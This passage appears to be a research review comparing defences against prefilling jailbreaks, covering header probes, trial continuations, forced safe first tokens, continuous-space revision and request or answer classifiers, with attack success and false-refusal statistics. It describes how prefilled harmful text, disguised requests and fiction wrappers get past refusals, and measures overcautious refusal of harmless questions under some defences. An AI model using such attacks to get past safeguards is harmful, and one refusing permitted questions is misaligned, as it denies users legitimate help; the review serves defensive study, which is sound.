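Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill. With the header, its refusal rate returned to more than 95%, even after 500 tokens, according to the main text. The appendix puts the rate at 90% or higher across all lengths and sets.

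The Claude test was only an approximation. Anthropic's interface didn't give access to activations, which ruled out the probe, and the researchers couldn't write the header themselves. They sent the harmful text as one assistant message and the word "assistant" as another, and assumed that Anthropic's software would put a header between them. If it joined the two messages instead, Claude saw only the extra word after the harmful text, and something other than a header must have caused its recovery.

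### Refusals and stops are not the same

The 0% and the 100% in the table measure different things. For the undefended and recovery-trained models, the researchers searched the next 50 tokens for phrases such as "I cannot". A model therefore counted as not refusing if it drifted into vague but harmless text, or if it began refusing only at the sixtieth token. When the probe stopped a model, there was no further text to search, so every stop counted as a refusal. The 100% is the probe's detection rate and doesn't show that Gemma would have refused.

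A later test removes some of the doubt about the low figures. Yang and colleagues, who developed J-Anchor, used a classifier to judge whether four models wrote harmful text after a 500-token prefill. Without a defence, they did so in 82–94% of cases, so the models did continue most of the time. The rate fell to 0–9% with the probe and to 0–33% with trial continuations, which worked worst on Qwen3-8B.

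The same test also shows that the probe works on prefills from a different model. Its harmful training examples and the original test prefills both came from a fine-tuned GPT model, so it might have learned to recognise that model's style. Yang and colleagues took their prefills from a version of Gemma 3 that doesn't refuse. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, they used the probes that Zhang and colleagues had released, and attacks still succeeded at most 2.5% of the time.

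### False alarms

Zhang and colleagues report almost no false alarms. On Gemma-2-9B, the probe flagged 0.4% of the XSTest questions and at most 1.8% of the questions in each of seven ordinary benchmarks. But these figures exclude the model's own refusals. Gemma refused 14% of the XSTest questions without the probe, so a user would see at least that many refusals with it running.

Yang and colleagues counted refusals by the whole system and found far more on some models. They used two judges, the refusal classifier WildGuard and the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table gives the percentage of harmless XSTest questions refused.

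| Model | WildGuard, no defence | WildGuard, probe | DeepSeek, no defence | DeepSeek, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6 | 8.4 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0 | 21.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.0 | 40.8 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.0 | 60.4 | 9.2 | 12.8 |

The two judges' results are close for the undefended models but differ for the probe, possibly because the probe cuts answers short and WildGuard classifies the fragments as refusals while DeepSeek classifies them as answers. If so, DeepSeek's low refusal figures make the probe look better than it is, because the user still wouldn't get a full answer.

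Math results also suggest that the probe interrupts harmless answers. On 100 GSM8K problems, accuracy fell from 94% to 86% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 94% to 85% for Gemma 4, but stayed at 84% for Llama. Trial continuations changed none of these scores. Yang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and they had to train the probes for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 themselves, so a more careful setup might do better.

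### What a second start says about the hypothesis

The trial continuations are more informative about the shallow alignment hypothesis than the probe is. With the same weights, request and 500 tokens of harmful text, adding the header raised Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate from about 0–1% to 79–94%, as measured by searches for refusal phrases. Gemma evidently had the information it needed and was able to refuse, but it continued the text until a new turn began.

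This fits shallow alignment well and suggests that distance from the last header may matter more than distance from the start of the answer. It also fits autoregressive consistency, since a new turn is a natural place for a text to change direction. Kwon's experiments also support this, since even activations copied from harmless requests restored refusals.

But it isn't clear which part of the conversation the model reacts to after the header. All the requests were openly harmful, and the models refused nearly all of them when asked directly. A model might be answering the request again and ignoring the harmful text in between. Placing harmful text after a harmless request could test this.

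Attacks that disguise the request provide a partial check, because the model has already failed to refuse them at the first header. AutoDAN, one such attack, succeeded against Gemma-2-9B 92% of the time without a defence and 6% of the time with trial continuations. The harmful text probably helped the model recognise what it was doing, although the model also got a new chance to refuse every 25 tokens.

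The benefit depended heavily on the model. These are average success rates on AdvBench for four attacks that work through the request:

| Model | No defence (%) | Trial continuation (%) | Probe (%) | Granite Guardian (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5 | 19.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0 | 31.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
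| Ministral-8B | 98.0 | 60.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

In Ministral, harm is easy to detect from the activations at the header, but the model often fails to refuse even there. So the failure comes mostly from not acting on the information rather than from lacking it. Zhang and colleagues describe the information as "innate safety" that the probe unlocks, which seems too strong. A model has to represent what a text is about to continue it competently, and Granite Guardian detected the harm about as well without access to the model's activations.

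Fitting the same kind of probe to base models would help settle this. If the probe worked equally well on them, the information would come from pretraining, and safety training would only have linked it to refusal at the start of a turn.

The fine-tuning results are consistent with that reading. After 1,000 steps of harmless training had eroded Gemma's resistance, the probe still stopped more than 99% of answers with a 100-token prefill. After harmful training, it stopped about 90%. But during the harmless training, AutoDAN's success rate against Gemma with the probe rose from 2% to as much as 50%.

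### Choosing the first word, or revising every word

Some defences exploit shallow alignment instead of correcting it. If the first word largely decides whether a model refuses, the software can choose that word. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 72 refusals from each model and recorded how they began. They then made the model start every answer, including answers to harmless requests, with a token drawn from these openings. For Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, that token was always "I".

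Many harmless answers can begin with "I", so forcing that token usually adds few refusals of harmless questions. Refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose by one or two percentage points on three models, but from 12.0% to 20.8% on Gemma. On Vicuna-7B, an older open model, adversarial suffixes succeeded 98% of the time without the forced token and never with it. An attack that nests the request in another task still succeeded 46% of the time, down from 100%.

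Longer forced openings have larger side effects. On Llama-2-7B, forcing one token lowered a general quality score by about 1.5%, and forcing four lowered it by 23.5%. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) tested a whole refusal phrase as a baseline on Llama-3.1-8B. The phrase made the model safer but raised its refusal rate on one set of harmless requests from 10% to 29%.

Gu and colleagues' method depends on the model choosing its first word. A prefill would take away that choice, and they did not test the method against one. Putting the safe word before the attacker's text might not help much. *ShallowDefend* forced models to decide on a refusal and then prefilled the start of a harmful answer. In models without the paper's safety training, a few prefilled tokens removed most of the protection. With the training, protection faded gradually in Llama, but Qwen3 gained little.

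Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, take the opposite approach and revise the whole answer at once. The model first writes a draft. The software then represents each position in the draft by adjustable scores for all the tokens in the vocabulary. With $y$ for all these scores, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model and $r$ for a reward model that rates the answer, each revision has the form

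$$y \leftarrow y + \eta\,\nabla_y\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \alpha\, r(x,y)\big] + \varepsilon$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\alpha$ the weight of the reward and $\varepsilon$ a little random noise. Because the reward depends on the complete answer, harm at the fiftieth token directly changes the scores there.

In one example, the KL divergence between the draft and the revised answer was about 5 at most positions and close to 8 near the end. This is almost the reverse of the curve that Qi and colleagues found, though it reflects the revision procedure rather than safety training. Still, it shows that alignment can affect every position if the method is designed to change them all.

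The prefilling test used only 50 harmful requests and short openings. No attack succeeded on the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 chat model. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the procedure took about 5 to 9 seconds per answer on two data-centre GPUs, and a user can't start reading until it finishes.

### Classifiers that read the request or the answer

A classifier that reads only the request gives the same verdict with or without a prefill. The request in a typical prefilling attack is openly harmful, so such a classifier should be an effective defence. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) describes a detector that uses the model's probabilities for the first token, before the model has written anything. Its average accuracy was at least 99.6% for each of six models in what the paper calls a prefilling test. However, the test only added an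 instruction to the request to start the response with "Sure, here is", whereas a real prefill would not have reached the detector.

A prefill can mislead a classifier that reads it along with the request. In *SafeThinker* (2026), by Fang, Luo and colleagues, a small classifier inside the model sorts inputs into three groups. Harmful ones get a fixed refusal, apparently safe ones go to a recovery-trained copy of the model, and uncertain ones go to a procedure that compares the copy's predictions with the original's. The classifier put many prefilled requests in the safe or uncertain group.

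With ten tokens prefilled, attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded 81.5% of the time without a defence, 3.3% with the full system, and 0.6% with the recovery-trained copy alone. So recovery training provided the protection against prefills, and the sorting slightly weakened it. The full system did better against some other attacks. For example, an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction succeeded 6.6% of the time on the copy alone and never on the full system.

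*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) reported that several defences based on activations at the prompt fail against prefills, but in November 2026 Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave the experimental results unsupported. The theoretical part still holds, though it shows little more than that a check for unusual activations will miss an attack that makes activations look normal.

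Llama Guard and Granite Guardian did so well after 500 tokens because they read the harmful text directly. The header probe's main advantage is speed. Zhang and colleagues found that each check took about 25 milliseconds, whatever the length of the answer, because the model had already processed the text. An external classifier of similar size took nearly half a second for an answer of 10,000 tokens.

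Zhao and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-7B would call its own answer illegal, then turned that test into another detector. A fine-tuned copy of the model checks the answer at a random fifth of the tokens, and the software substitutes a fixed refusal if the copy readily agrees that the text is illegal. Across seven attacks made through the request, the share of attacks that failed rose from 31% to 95%. Like the header probe, this method detects harm and stops the answer but doesn't make the original model more likely to refuse.

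### Who can switch the defences off

All of these checks run in software around the model, except for the recovery-trained copy in *SafeThinker*. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave that software out without any training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend their method for models that a company runs on its own servers. Recovery training changes the model's weights, so an attacker has to do some work to undo it, although a little fine-tuning on harmless data can be enough.

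A company that hosts a model can keep users from disabling the checks. But it can also reject prefills altogether, as Anthropic does for its newer models, which takes no extra computation and can't mistake a harmless question for a harmful one. Checks during writing make more sense for a host that wants to keep prefills for legitimate developers, or that worries about attacks in the request itself, since it has to accept requests. Even then, users who see the answer as the model writes it may read some harmful text before the next check stops it.
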